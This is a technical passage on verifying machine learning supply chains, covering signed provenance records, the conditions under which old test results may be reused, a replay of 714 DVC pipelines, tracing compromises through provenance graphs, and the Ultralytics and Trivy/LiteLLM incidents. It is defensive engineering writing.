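Suppose an attacker swapped batch 6 after the collector signed R, and nobody verified the batch before cleaning it. An engineer now wants to compress M1. A checkpoint before packaging runs the checks.

The owner's signature on the layout is valid and the layout hasn't expired. The digest of M1 is 7e1b..., which matches the training record, and that record leads back to D and R. Every signature verifies, and each comes from a signer whom the layout lists for that step. All five steps have records. The checkpoint then compares outputs with inputs:

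```
output of             input to
collect   R   3f0a... prepare   R   8d21...   no match
prepare   D   c90f... train     D   c90f...   match
train     M1  7e1b... evaluate  M1  7e1b...   match
```

The checkpoint blocks M1 and logs that the preparation step read a different R from the one the collector signed. It can detect the swap because the preparation software recorded the digest of the data it read, even though nobody checked that digest at the time.

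The same comparison exposes other tampering. If the evaluation team never tests M1, there is no evaluation record, and the engineer can't delete the step from the layout without invalidating the owner's signature. If someone replaces the weights after training, the new file's digest doesn't appear in any training record. The attacker could write a new record, but would have to sign it with the training cluster's key to pass check 4.

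A checkpoint can also detect some reordering of stages. Suppose the evaluation team tests an early save of the weights while training is still running, and the company then tries to release the final weights, M1. The evaluation record contains the early save's digest, which doesn't match M1's. Because in-toto enforces order through digests, not timestamps, it can't detect the order of two tests that only read M1. If their order matters, the owner has to make the first test's report an input to the second. Sun and Evans (2026), researchers at Dell, reported building a machine learning pipeline whose checks detect unverified or mis-ordered stages.

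### Checking at every boundary

The checkpoint caught the swap, but only after the company had cleaned the data, trained for almost nine hours and evaluated the result. Late checking can also be a security risk. When the security firm X41 D-Sec (2023) audited in-toto, its most severe finding was that only the final recipient verifies the chain, so people in the middle receive files with signed records but use them before anything has checked them.

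An attacker could therefore replace a build script or tests on the way to the next person, whose machine would run the replacement. In machine learning, the file might be a pickle file that an evaluator loads. An attacker who controls the evaluator's machine may also control what it signs, so the final check could find nothing wrong. *Security Audit '23*, the in-toto project's reply, says that the developers had known of the problem for years and that correct use avoids it. They prefer to create records in a separate place from the untrusted files, which protects the records but still lets the malicious file run. Verifying the inputs before the stage starts prevents both false records and running the malicious file, at least when the file no longer matches its record. Another SLSA blog post (2025) gives the example of Fritoto, a project whose release process verifies the source code's attestations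 before any other step may run.

Checking the whole history at every boundary repeats a lot of work. The guest post on in-toto policies describes a verifier that avoids this by signing its verdict. The signed verdict contains the digest of the artifact, the policy, the records the verifier examined, the time, and a result of PASSED or FAILED. The next stage checks the signature, the digest, the result and the age of the verdict, which may be at most 24 hours in the demonstration. The log entry from one checkpoint can therefore serve as evidence at the next. Anyone who doubts the verdict can rerun the verification on the same records and should get the same result.

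### When a test result counts as evidence

A layout is better for establishing who did what to which file than for establishing whether an old result still applies. X41 D-Sec also found that an attacker could reuse a step's record from an earlier version of the product, or present a layout that the owner had replaced but that hadn't yet expired. The in-toto project treats the old-layout problem as outside its scope and refers users to The Update Framework, a system for distributing software updates securely.

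The problem matters most for tests, because teams often reuse old results to avoid running expensive tests again. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out six conditions that an *evidence record* has to meet. An evidence record is a signed test result bound to the digests of what was tested, the policy and the intended use. The policy contains a *contract* for each test, which lists the test's *declared dependencies* (the inputs declared able to change its result), the maximum age of a result, and the keys that may be used to sign one.

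| Condition | What the checkpoint requires | What this would stop for M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised signature | The signature verifies under a key in the test's contract | The training team signs its own passing result |
| Matching contract | The record contains the digest of the current contract | A result from before the company changed the list of dependencies |
| Matching context | The record and the release have the same intended use, setting and risk tier | A result for an internal tool, offered for a public service |
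| Matching dependencies | The record covers exactly the declared dependencies, with the same digests as the release | A result for last month's weights |
| Freshness | The result is no older than the maximum age | A 40-day-old result where the limit is 30 days |
| Pass status | The test passed | A failed test |

To state the fourth condition exactly, let *D*(*k*) be the declared dependencies of test *k*, and let *v*(*d*) be the digest of dependency *d* in the proposed release. The record must list exactly the dependencies in *D*(*k*), and the digest it records for each dependency *d* must equal *v*(*d*). A test that ran at time *t*₀ with maximum age *τ* is fresh enough to count at time *t* only if *t* ≤ *t*₀ + *τ*.

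A release may go ahead if it includes the digest of the policy now in force and has a valid record for every test the policy requires for its risk tier. Each record is bound to its own contract, not to the whole policy, so the company can change the rules for one test without repeating the others. This leaves a gap, because a contract as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla define it doesn't include the pass mark. If the company raised the mark from 90% to 95%, an old pass at 92% would still count unless the pass mark was among the declared dependencies.

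The risk tier also needs protection, since a team could claim a lower one to avoid some of the tests. In the prototype, risk classification is a mandatory test, and the test's record contains the digest of the context. Claiming a lower tier changes the context, so its digest no longer matches the one in the record.

### Why the scheduler shouldn't decide

After a change, software that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call the planner works out which tests to run again. Green ticks on a dashboard usually mean only that every test on the planner's list has passed. That doesn't guarantee the product is ready for release, because the planner may have a bug. If someone replaces D and the planner wrongly concludes that the fairness test doesn't need repeating, the test won't run and the dashboard won't show it as missing.

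The checkpoint should therefore take the list of mandatory tests from the policy and ignore the planner. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that a planner error cannot then cause the release of a product that lacks a valid record for a mandatory test, because the decision depends only on the release, the policy and the evidence records. A faulty planner can still waste time by running unnecessary tests or by leaving out one that the checkpoint requires.

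This mistake exists in widely used tools. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and doesn't stop a code change from merging, even when the job is a required check. Anyone with write access to a repository can also set the state of any status check in it. CircleCI, another service that runs automated tests, planned to report skipped jobs as successes too. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it decided to report nothing for them instead, so that required checks have to run and pass. These systems check code changes rather than model releases, but a team that uses them to promote a model gets the same behaviour.

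### Three designs against nine manipulations

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a prototype and compared it with two weaker designs, which they consider close to common practice. One releases a product when every scheduled test has passed. The other requires a signed passing record for each mandatory test and checks that the release names the current policy, but doesn't check who signed the record, when they signed it, or which files and use it covers. The experiment's policy had nine tests and three risk tiers. Each scenario started from a release with complete and valid evidence, then introduced a change.

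| Manipulation | Trusts the scheduler | Checks signatures only | Checks every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a test after the dataset changes | Released | Released | Held |
| Team reuses evidence from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edits a failing result into a pass | Released | Held | Held |
| Model team signs its own result | Released | Released | Held |
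| Evidence is past its maximum age | Held | Released | Held |
| Policy changes before release | Released | Held | Held |
| Team claims a lower risk tier | Released | Released | Held |
| Mandatory test never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| Test depends on something undeclared | Released | Released | Released |
| **Held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The design that relies on the scheduler held the case with expired evidence only because the planner reran the test and the new run failed. It let the other eight cases through because all their scheduled tests passed.

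The signature-only design did better against crude tampering, because editing a record invalidates its signature and a missing record is easy to spot. The design failed when every record was genuine but belonged to other data, another deployment or an earlier date, or came from a signer with no authority over that test. A team in a hurry could cause the same failure by attaching last month's report by mistake.

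The full design also released the two legitimate products in the experiment and held another that had genuinely failed a test. It missed one manipulation, an undeclared dependency, which any checkpoint that relies on the list of declared dependencies would also miss.

The result of eight out of nine isn't a detection rate, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla both chose the manipulations and built the checks, and each of the eight breaks a rule that the prototype enforces. The experiment shows that the rules work as intended when the keys are safe, the authorised testers report honestly, and nobody has tampered with the checkpoint or its policy. The prototype also isn't connected to a real model registry or to the software that runs a pipeline. The results for the weaker designs are more informative, because they show a company using one of those designs which mistakes would get through.

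The extra checks take very little time. The full design took about 42 microseconds per record on a laptop, most of it spent verifying signatures. With nine mandatory tests, 95% of decisions took at most 0.40 milliseconds, and with 1,000 tests, at most 45 milliseconds. Computing the artifacts' digests takes far longer.

### Artifacts that arrive without signatures

The prototype either releases an artifact or holds it. This works inside a company that can require its own teams to sign their artifacts. It works less well for models from a public hub, because their publishers may never have signed them, and rejecting every unsigned model would exclude much of what people want to use.

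Tan and colleagues propose a *promotion gate* that can allow, quarantine or block an artifact before it enters any trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, enforces safe loading, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the packages and files for malware. It can also use findings from any runtime monitoring tools the company already has. It records every decision in a machine-readable format.

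In their example, a team downloads weights and a tokenizer for fine-tuning. The files have no signature, and the weights are in a format that can run code when someone loads them. The gate applies its format rules, scans the embedded scripts and quarantines the files. Its record lists the missing claims, the scan results and possible remedies, such as converting the weights to a safe format or obtaining a signature from the publisher. The company may then load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment. If the model tries to start unexpected programs or connect to the internet, the gate blocks it.

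Having quarantine as a separate outcome from refusal lets a checkpoint distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something is wrong. An unsigned model lacks evidence that may turn up later. M1 in the example above had complete evidence, but it showed that the two digests of R didn't match, and more documentation wouldn't change that.

Tan and colleagues have proposed the promotion gate but have not yet reported results. They plan to test it on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors. They expect the backdoored models to be difficult because file scans can't reliably detect subtle backdoors. Among other things, they plan to measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so the more useful figures will be how often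 the gate stops harmless models and how often its records include next steps. If most downloads are quarantined with no clear remedy, staff will probably start approving them without checking.

### Failing closed

A checkpoint *fails closed* if it holds an artifact when evidence is missing or it can't verify the evidence, and *fails open* if it lets the artifact through. The same choice arises when the checkpoint itself breaks down. For example, Google Cloud has a service that checks container images before they run, and customers choose what happens if their cluster can't reach it. Failing open lets an attacker who can cut the connection deploy anything, while failing closed means an outage of the service stops every deployment, including urgent security fixes.

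A checkpoint can itself stop a company's work. Engineers at the payments company Block added provenance checks to a controller they already ran, partly because a second controller would have added new ways to fail. They also wanted every refusal to give developers information they could act on.

Strict rules are also hard to apply to old software. SLSA says that verifying dependencies almost always requires some exceptions, because some component down the chain will have no provenance. For example, the compiler used to build a program was itself built with an earlier compiler, and so on back to a time before anyone kept such records. An exception is least risky when it covers a single digest and has an expiry date. An exception for a whole supplier also covers anything an attacker later publishes in that supplier's name.

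Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a "breakglass" option for emergencies. A developer adds a flag to the deployment, which lets the image run even if it violates the policy, and the audit log records the flag for the incident team to review. The team can then detect a violation only after the image has been allowed to run. An attacker who can edit the deployment can presumably add the flag too, so the option's safety depends on the team regularly reading the log.

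Policy errors cause much of the blocked work, and a company can find many of them before it enforces the policy. Google Cloud has a dry-run mode for this, in which images that violate the policy still deploy while the team tests it. Turning the mode on in the default rule lets every image through, so the checkpoint stops nothing until the company remembers to turn it off.

Holding an artifact also does much less harm at some boundaries than at others. If the company holds R for a day because a signature is missing, training starts a day late. If it lets a bad R through, it may have to throw away D, M1, M2 and everything built on them, so there is little reason to fail open that early. At deployment, a hold can keep an urgent fix from users, so an emergency override is easier to justify there. For a routine update, the company can keep the last approved version of S1 running while the new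 one waits.

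## When can a checkpoint reuse an earlier test result?

The surest way to know that a release passes its tests is to rerun them all after every change. Few teams do this, because it costs too much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) through eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees to model providers. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a software-engineering benchmark with an expensive model costs more than $2,200. Tests also take time. In *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 36 reviews completed by AI models in a research workflow took a median of about 12 minutes.

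Much of the rerunning would also be pointless. For example, correcting a typo in M1's documentation can't change its score. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a model update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes.

Common tools therefore reuse results. Amazon's SageMaker can copy the output of an earlier successful run of a step with the same settings and inputs. AWS's *Caching pipeline steps* notes that customers have to turn this on and choose how old the earlier run can be. Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for machine learning pipelines, reuses results by default. The team lists each stage's command, dependencies, parameters and outputs in `dvc.yaml`. DVC's *Running pipelines* explains that the tool skips a stage if its command, dependencies and parameters haven't changed.

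A reused test result can have a valid signature and still be out of date. If someone changes the scoring code after the test runs, and nobody listed that code as a dependency, every digest in the record will still match even though the old code produced the score.

### When reusing and rerunning give the same answer

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, whose six conditions for a valid evidence record appeared in the previous section, also asked when reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every mandatory test. They prove that it does if four things hold:

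1. **Complete declarations.** Each test's declared dependencies include every input that can change its decision.
2. **Comparison by digest.** The checkpoint compares every dependency by digest, or under a written rule about which differences don't matter.
3. **Repeatable decisions.** The same inputs always give the same decision, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule.
4. **Enforcement.** The checkpoint requires a valid record for every mandatory test.

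Let *D*(*k*) again be the declared dependencies of test *k*, and let *N*(*k*) be the smallest set of inputs that can change its decision, including code, configuration and environment. Declarations are complete if *N*(*k*) ⊆ *D*(*k*) for every test. If they are complete and the tests are repeatable, reusing valid records gives the same decisions as rerunning every test. A test without a valid record has to run either way. For a test with one, the checkpoint has already confirmed that everything in *D*(*k*) matches the release, so everything in *N*(*k*) matches too, and rerunning the test would give the same decision.

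Some real tools break these conditions. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Building Pipeline*, SageMaker's step caching tracks only where an input file is stored and doesn't compare digests. A team that corrects a faulty test set and uploads it under the same name will therefore keep getting the score from the faulty one. Make, a build tool from the 1970s, uses modification times. In 24 scenarios that Liu and colleagues constructed, Make produced a correct and properly supported result in 18, while a method that compared contents did so in all 24.

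In the same experiment, Make succeeded in only 14 scenarios when its list of dependencies left out the policy, which is itself an input. It failed every scenario in which someone had simply edited the policy. The scenarios target known weaknesses, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Liu and colleagues also studied a real rule change, in which a research team replaced the software that interpreted its archived reports. Reusing the old results would have been wrong for 11 of 312 records. In one of the 11, only the recorded source changed, while the number and its status stayed the same, so comparing values would have missed the change.

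Language model outputs are hard to repeat exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model's output can change with the batch size and with the number and version of the graphics processors, even when the software always picks the most likely next token. A statistical rule helps a team handle this noise, but it doesn't guarantee the same decision every time. If the true score is close to the pass mark, two honest runs under the same rule can score on opposite sides of it.

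### One missing dependency

Suppose the company requires M1 to catch at least 90% of the harmful messages in its test set. The script `evaluate.py` runs the test and imports a helper file, `metrics.py`, which counts a message as caught if M1 gives it a score of 0.3 or more. M1 catches 93 of the 100 harmful messages and passes. An engineer then notices that the live service blocks only messages that score 0.5 or more, and changes the threshold in `metrics.py` to match. With the new threshold, M1 catches 84 and fails.

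The test's contract lists M1, the test set and `evaluate.py`, but nobody thought of the helper file:

```
              stored record   release
M1            7e1b...         7e1b...    match
test set      2c90...         2c90...    match
evaluate.py   b41e...         b41e...    match
metrics.py    not declared    changed    not compared

stored result:  93%, pass
fresh result:   84%, fail
```

The stored record meets all six conditions, so the checkpoint releases M1. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help, because the checkpoint would have received the same record, digests and policy if the engineer had not changed `metrics.py`. Releasing M1 would have been right in that case, and the checkpoint has to make the same decision when it receives the same evidence.

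Programmers know this problem from ordinary software. *Nix* (2026) gives an example in which the file `main.c` includes `helper.h`. Make doesn't read source code, so it doesn't detect this dependency and keeps the old program after someone edits `helper.h`.

### Replaying 714 pipelines

To find out how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected public repositories that use DVC. From 3,524 candidates, they kept those with at least two stages, a Python stage they could analyse and ten usable commits. Removing copies left 714 pipelines with 38,083 commits. The median pipeline had four stages and 23 commits.

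For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would rerun and which it would reuse. They then analysed the code without running it, following the imports from each stage's script to every local file it depends on and adding any configuration files the code names. They recorded a stale reuse when DVC would have reused a stage even though one of these files had changed in a way that could matter (a new comment didn't count). In this comparison, a stage stands in for a test and the stage's output stands in for the test's evidence.

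DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, and 71% of commits needed no rerun. But 3.3% of commits led to a stale reuse. Those commits were concentrated in 218 pipelines (31% of the total), and the median pipeline had none. When the two researchers ran their own prototype over the same histories, its checkpoint released all 1,237 commits with a stale reuse.

Missing dependencies are mostly clerical errors. DVC doesn't work out a stage's dependencies from its command, so in the documentation's example the author writes the script's name twice, once in the command and once in the list of dependencies. In the latest version of each repository, 6% of stages with a Python script didn't list that script. Of the stages that import local code, 74% left out at least some of it. These gaps usually do no harm, because the unlisted file rarely changes unless a listed one changes too.

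A changed dependency doesn't always change the result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore drew 40 stale reuses at random and read the code:

| What they found | Events |
|---|---|
| Real undeclared dependency, and the change plausibly altered the output | 14 |
| Real undeclared dependency, but a harmless change | 22 |
| Mistake by the analysis software | 4 |

The 14 changes that would plausibly have altered a test result included a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) for agents in a benchmark and a text-cleaning step that someone had switched back on. The harmless changes were mostly additions such as extra logging or a new helper function. If 14 in 40 is typical, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that would plausibly have been different in a fresh run. With a sample of only 40, the margin of error runs from about 0.7% to 1.7%.

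Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Evaluation stages made up 15% of stage runs but 29% of stale reuses. The replay didn't isolate a reason, but a likely one is that changing how a score is calculated touches only code, which teams forget to list as an input. New data or a retrained model is normally listed, so it triggers a new evaluation. Consistent with this, 8.9% of commits that touched code led to a stale reuse, compared with 0.9% of those that touched DVC's pointers to data files. The grouping is rough because the researchers identified evaluation stages by words such as "test" or "score" in their names and commands. When they counted only stages that formally register metrics or plots, 0.9% of commits reused a stale result.

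These numbers may not carry over to a company's release process. Many public DVC repositories are course projects or personal experiments, a commit is not a release, and companies may declare their dependencies more or less carefully. However, the rate was similar among larger and more active projects, between 3.0% and 4.8% in every subset examined. The true rate of undeclared changes is probably higher, because reading code without running it misses files that a program finds at run time and data from outside the repository.

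The researchers also tried running the affected stages before and after each change, which is a better test than reading the code. They sampled 40 of the 124 events that looked suitable, but only three gave a clean comparison. The output changed in one of these, a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave, where the commit had added 13 input features. It stayed the same in the other two. In a fourth event, the stage ran before the commit and crashed after it, so reusing the earlier result would have meant passing a stage that no longer worked. Another four gave different outputs in two runs of the same commit, and the other 32 couldn't run properly, often because a file or package was missing. The 1.2% estimate is therefore based almost entirely on two people's reading of the code.

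### One line in Cook County

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses a machine learning model to set initial home values, on which property taxes depend. The county has over one million residential properties. The office publishes the whole pipeline. One stage trains the model on past sales, another estimates the value of every home, and a third evaluates the estimates. The evaluation includes three statistics that assessors use to check whether valuations are consistent and whether cheap and expensive homes get equal treatment. Each stage runs its own script in R, a programming language for statistics. The office instructs users to run the pipeline with DVC and notes that each stage "will run only if necessary".

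Until August 2024, the office's `dvc.yaml` listed the data, parameters and outputs of each stage, but not the scripts. On 24 January 2024, someone corrected one line of the evaluation script. The line applied a bound of 1 to the estimated values before the script calculated the three statistics. It used `pmin`, which returns the smaller of two numbers, so an estimate of $300,000 would have become $1. The correction replaced `pmin` with `pmax`, which returns the larger, so that only estimates below 1 change. The commit's title, "Boot 0 or sub-0 values from ratio stats", suggests that this was the original intention.

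The evaluation's declared dependencies in DVC did not include the script. According to Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, running the pipeline after the correction would therefore have skipped the evaluation and kept the old statistics, and a checkpoint that compared declared dependencies would have accepted them. DVC's dry run, which automated checks can use to confirm that a pipeline is up to date, relies on the same list, so it would not have flagged the evaluation as out of date either.

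The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, and 50 of those involved the evaluation stage. That month the maintainers added every script to its stage's dependencies, and the replay found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits.

This does not show that the office relied on a wrong statistic, because the replay only calculates what DVC would have done, and staff can run the scripts by hand or force DVC to rerun everything with a single option. The case is still evidence that the analysis finds real gaps, since the office's own maintainers made the correction that the analysis would have recommended. The clean record afterwards is weaker evidence because it comes from the same analysis software.

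### Finding the missing dependencies

The Cook County maintainers fixed their list by hand. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared several automatic rules on the same 38,083 commits:

| What triggers a rerun | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale reuse | The same, if every environment change counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any commit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A change to a declared dependency | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
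| As above, or to imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| As above, or to environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A declared dependency; everything reruns if a file that no stage declares has changed | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code to the rule removed nearly nine-tenths of the stale reuse and increased the work by 1.8 percentage points. The figure for extra work is more dependable than the figure for stale reuse. The researchers found stale reuse by following imports, so a rule that follows the same imports was bound to remove most of it. The remaining stale reuse comes from configuration files that the code mentions by name. Neither the rule nor the measurement covers files that a program finds only at run time.

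The amount of retesting also depends on how the code's modules depend on each other. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) tie each test result to one combined hash of a code module and everything it imports, directly or indirectly. They simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five public software projects. In FastAPI, where hundreds of small examples depend on one central package, only 7.9% of results needed a new test. In Gin, which has seven modules, 81.9% did. Hashing only the module itself took less work but missed 23% to 68% of the tests that needed repeating.

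Changes to the environment are harder to judge, because the files that list library versions or describe the container don't show on their own whether an update affects a score. These files changed in 12% of commits. The cautious choice is to rerun every Python stage after such a change, which brings the share of stage runs to 26.2%. For a language model, the environment also includes the engine that runs it, which *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies as a previously undocumented source of variation in test results.

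A test result can depend even on the date. Many services insert today's date into the system prompt, where users don't see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice, maths, coding and translation tasks, changing only that date. Between the best and worst dates in 2024, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths. Two ordinary dates would differ by much less, and in a comparison on one model, the date caused only slightly more variation than the batch size did. But a model that barely passes on Monday could still fail on Tuesday, and Monday's signed record would still match every declared digest. Declaring the date as a dependency would invalidate every record at midnight. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date where possible, or else fixing it and reporting it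 with the result, though people will still use the model on other dates.

A checkpoint can rerun every stage whenever a file that no stage declares has changed. This rule needs no analysis of imports, but it avoids only 45.3% of stage runs because many commits change such a file. It can still miss a necessary rerun. If one stage declares a file and another uses it without declaring it, a change to that file doesn't trigger the full rerun, and the second stage keeps its old result.

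### Rerunning a sample

A team can also rerun a random share of the tests it would otherwise reuse and compare the new results with the stored ones. If it reruns a fraction *ρ* of them, and a missing dependency affects a test in *n* releases, the chance that the team never notices is (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *n* = 10:

(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A team that reruns a tenth of its reused tests has about a one-in-three chance of missing the problem in all of the first ten affected releases, and that chance falls below 5% only after 29. The formula also assumes that every rerun of an affected test gives a visibly different result. If only 35% do, as the audit of 40 events suggests, the chance of missing the problem is about 70% after ten releases and 36% after 29.

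Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated this on the real histories. When a tenth of reused stages were rerun and the reruns exposed every stale stage among them, declaring each missing dependency as it was found removed 22% of the commits with stale reuse. These individual repairs could not keep up because new files kept adding undeclared dependencies. Automatically declaring all imported code after the first discovery removed 55%, and doing so from the start removed 87%. When reruns exposed only 35% of the stale stages they covered, the first two figures fell to 12% and 41%.

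Sampling can, however, catch dependencies that code analysis would never find, such as a data file on another server. It works only for tests that give consistent results. Otherwise, the team has to run the same version several times to measure how much its results vary before it can tell a missing dependency from noise.

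## How do the records locate a compromise and limit its spread?

Eventually, a rerun, a new test or a user complaint reveals a wrong answer from a product that passed every check. The team then has to find where the fault entered and what else inherited it. It can do both by searching a graph that the signed records already contain.

The records form a graph in which each artifact is a node, identified by its digest, and arrows run from each step's inputs to its outputs. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, in *Building Trust in AI*, compare this graph to a family tree in which each data source has its own branch. The machines, scripts and tools that produced the artifacts should also be nodes, because a compromise could have started in any of them. The record for M1 already includes most of them in its builder field and list of dependencies.

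The backward search lists the ancestors of every bad output and keeps only those that all the bad outputs share. It then removes the ancestors of any output known to be good. Once the team has confirmed which of the remaining suspects is the origin, the forward search follows the arrows from it and lists every descendant. The team holds the descendants that nobody has deployed and recalls the rest. With Anc for ancestors and Desc for descendants:

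```
suspects  =  Anc(bad 1) ∩ Anc(bad 2) ∩ ...
             minus  Anc(good 1) ∪ Anc(good 2) ∪ ...

affected  =  Desc(origin)
```

### Two faults with the same symptoms

Suppose the company in the running example now has two preparation machines, P1 and P2. P1 made D from the customer messages in R and also cleaned a set of invoices, I, for an unrelated product. P2 made another dataset, E, from R, using the same script with different settings. The company trains all its models on the same cluster, with the same code and container image.

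```
R --P1--> D --> M1 --> Q1 --> S1    wrong on the odd phrase
          |
          +---> M2 ---------> S2    wrong on the odd phrase
R --P2--> E --> M3 ---------> S3    right on the odd phrase
I --P1--> F --> M4 ---------> S4    sorts invoices, not tested
```

In the first version of the story, someone alters D on the storage server after the preparation team has signed it, and both training runs read the altered file, D′, without checking it. The common ancestors of S1 and S2 are D′, the training code, the container image and the cluster. S3 shares the last three, so only D′ is left. No preparation record lists the digest of D′ as an output, so the backward search ends there. Someone must have changed the file between the time on P1's record and the start of the first training run, so the team can check the storage server's access log for those hours. The forward search finds five artifacts: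 M1, M2, Q1, S1 and S2. The original D was fine, so the team can retrain from a backup if it has one.

In the second version, an intruder controls P1 and its signing key and adds the bad messages during cleaning, so every digest matches and every signature verifies. S1 and S2 share R, the cleaning script, P1 and its settings, D, and the three training items. S3 removes R, the script and the training items from that list, leaving P1, its settings and D. A person can read the settings file in a minute, and running the same script with those settings on P2 would show whether an uncompromised machine produces D.

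The forward search has to start from P1 this time, which makes it larger. It finds D and its five descendants, and also F, M4 and S4, which nobody had complained about. It also finds the test set that P1 split off, so the evaluation reports that relied on that set are suspect. If the team knows when the intruder got in, it can ignore P1's earlier runs. If not, it has to include every run since the last date on which it is sure P1 was clean.

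Even if S4 works perfectly, P1 could still be compromised. A file with a given digest is always the same file, but a machine can work correctly one day and not the next. Good outputs are therefore decent evidence about files but weak evidence about machines, people and keys. The same is true of the training cluster in the first version, which drops off the list mainly because a dataset with no recorded origin is a much better explanation.

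### When the search blames the wrong thing

The backward search assumes a single origin. If an engineer swaps Q1 and somebody else tampers with M2, then both S1 and S2 are bad, and the search returns D, P1 and its settings, none of which is at fault. Comparing digests along each path would expose both changes, so the team should do this before intersecting the paths. Sorting the bad outputs by symptom and tracing each group separately also helps.

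Harm that appears only sometimes can cause the opposite error by removing the real origin from the list. Suppose the poison was in R after all, and M3 learned it only weakly, so that S3 fails on one in twenty uses of the phrase. A tester who tries ten messages has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no failure. S3 then counts as good, and the search removes R. It's safer to move ancestors like R to the bottom of the list than to delete them.

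A missing record for Q1 stops the forward search from reaching S1, as in the original example. It also stops the backward search from finding a common ancestor of S1 and S2. A cautious team treats an artifact with no recorded parents as a possible descendant of every other artifact, and holds it until someone shows otherwise.

A team without signed records can still recover much of a software library's history afterwards. In *From Component Snapshots to Lifecycle Traces*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that traces each library through coding, build, release, deployment and running. On 105 open-source projects, it correctly identified the library's origin 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the programming language, and where the library ended up 71% to 98% of the time. Libraries are easier to trace than datasets or the models used in training, so the figures for a model's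 full history would probably be lower.

The same work shows that a list of descendants can be too long. In the Java project Druid, Li and colleagues counted 522 components at the build stage and 76 in the release. Of the 173 known vulnerabilities that matched the build, 94 were in components that never reached the release. Nobody can clear models M1 and M2 by this kind of inspection, so they stay on the list until they pass tests or the company retrains them.

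### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for image-recognition models. In December 2024 an attacker got four malicious versions of it onto the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers get Python libraries. The attacker released them in two rounds, and attestations helped investigators see that each round had used a different route.

The project used Trusted Publishing, which lets PyPI accept releases from a named automated job on GitHub. The job receives a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a long-lived token (a secret that works like a password). The publishing software also attaches an attestation linking the package to the job that built it.

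According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the packages in the first round had attestations with entries in Sigstore's transparency log, so investigators could tell that they came from the project's own build job and not from someone with a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be either in the source repository or in something the build added. The attacker turned out to have poisoned the build cache, where GitHub's jobs keep files between runs to save time.

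The packages in the second round had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them with an old PyPI token that the build job could still read. According to PyPI, the token may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing.

The attestations stopped neither round because installation tools weren't checking them. If a user's checkpoint had required an attestation from the usual job, it would have blocked the second round but not the first, whose attestations were genuine. The missing attestations were a clue only because the project normally had them, so this sign wouldn't help with a library that has never published any.

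### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically as a check before each release. In March 2026, attackers used Trivy itself as an entry point.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, dates the start of the compromise to late February, when attackers used a misconfigured GitHub job to extract a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the packaged step that runs Trivy in GitHub jobs. A tag is a movable label for a saved version of the code, so projects that referred to the step by one of the redirected tags began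 running the new code without changing anything.

The malicious script had 204 lines. The first half collected passwords, keys and tokens from the machine, and the second half was the real scanner, so users got their normal scan results.

The attackers disguised the redirected tags by copying the author, dates and message of each original commit. But each copy was dated years before its parent commit, which was from March 2026, and it lacked the original's GitHub signature. The jobs followed the tags without checking, though anyone who compared a copy with its parent could have spotted the forgery.

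One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, lists three contributing causes: all the steps of the automated pipeline shared one environment, that environment stored the credentials for publishing releases as permanent secrets, and the scanning step didn't require a specific version of Trivy. The compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials for PyPI.

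With these, the attackers could skip the pipeline. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggests that they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI on 24 March. The source repository did not contain the malicious code.

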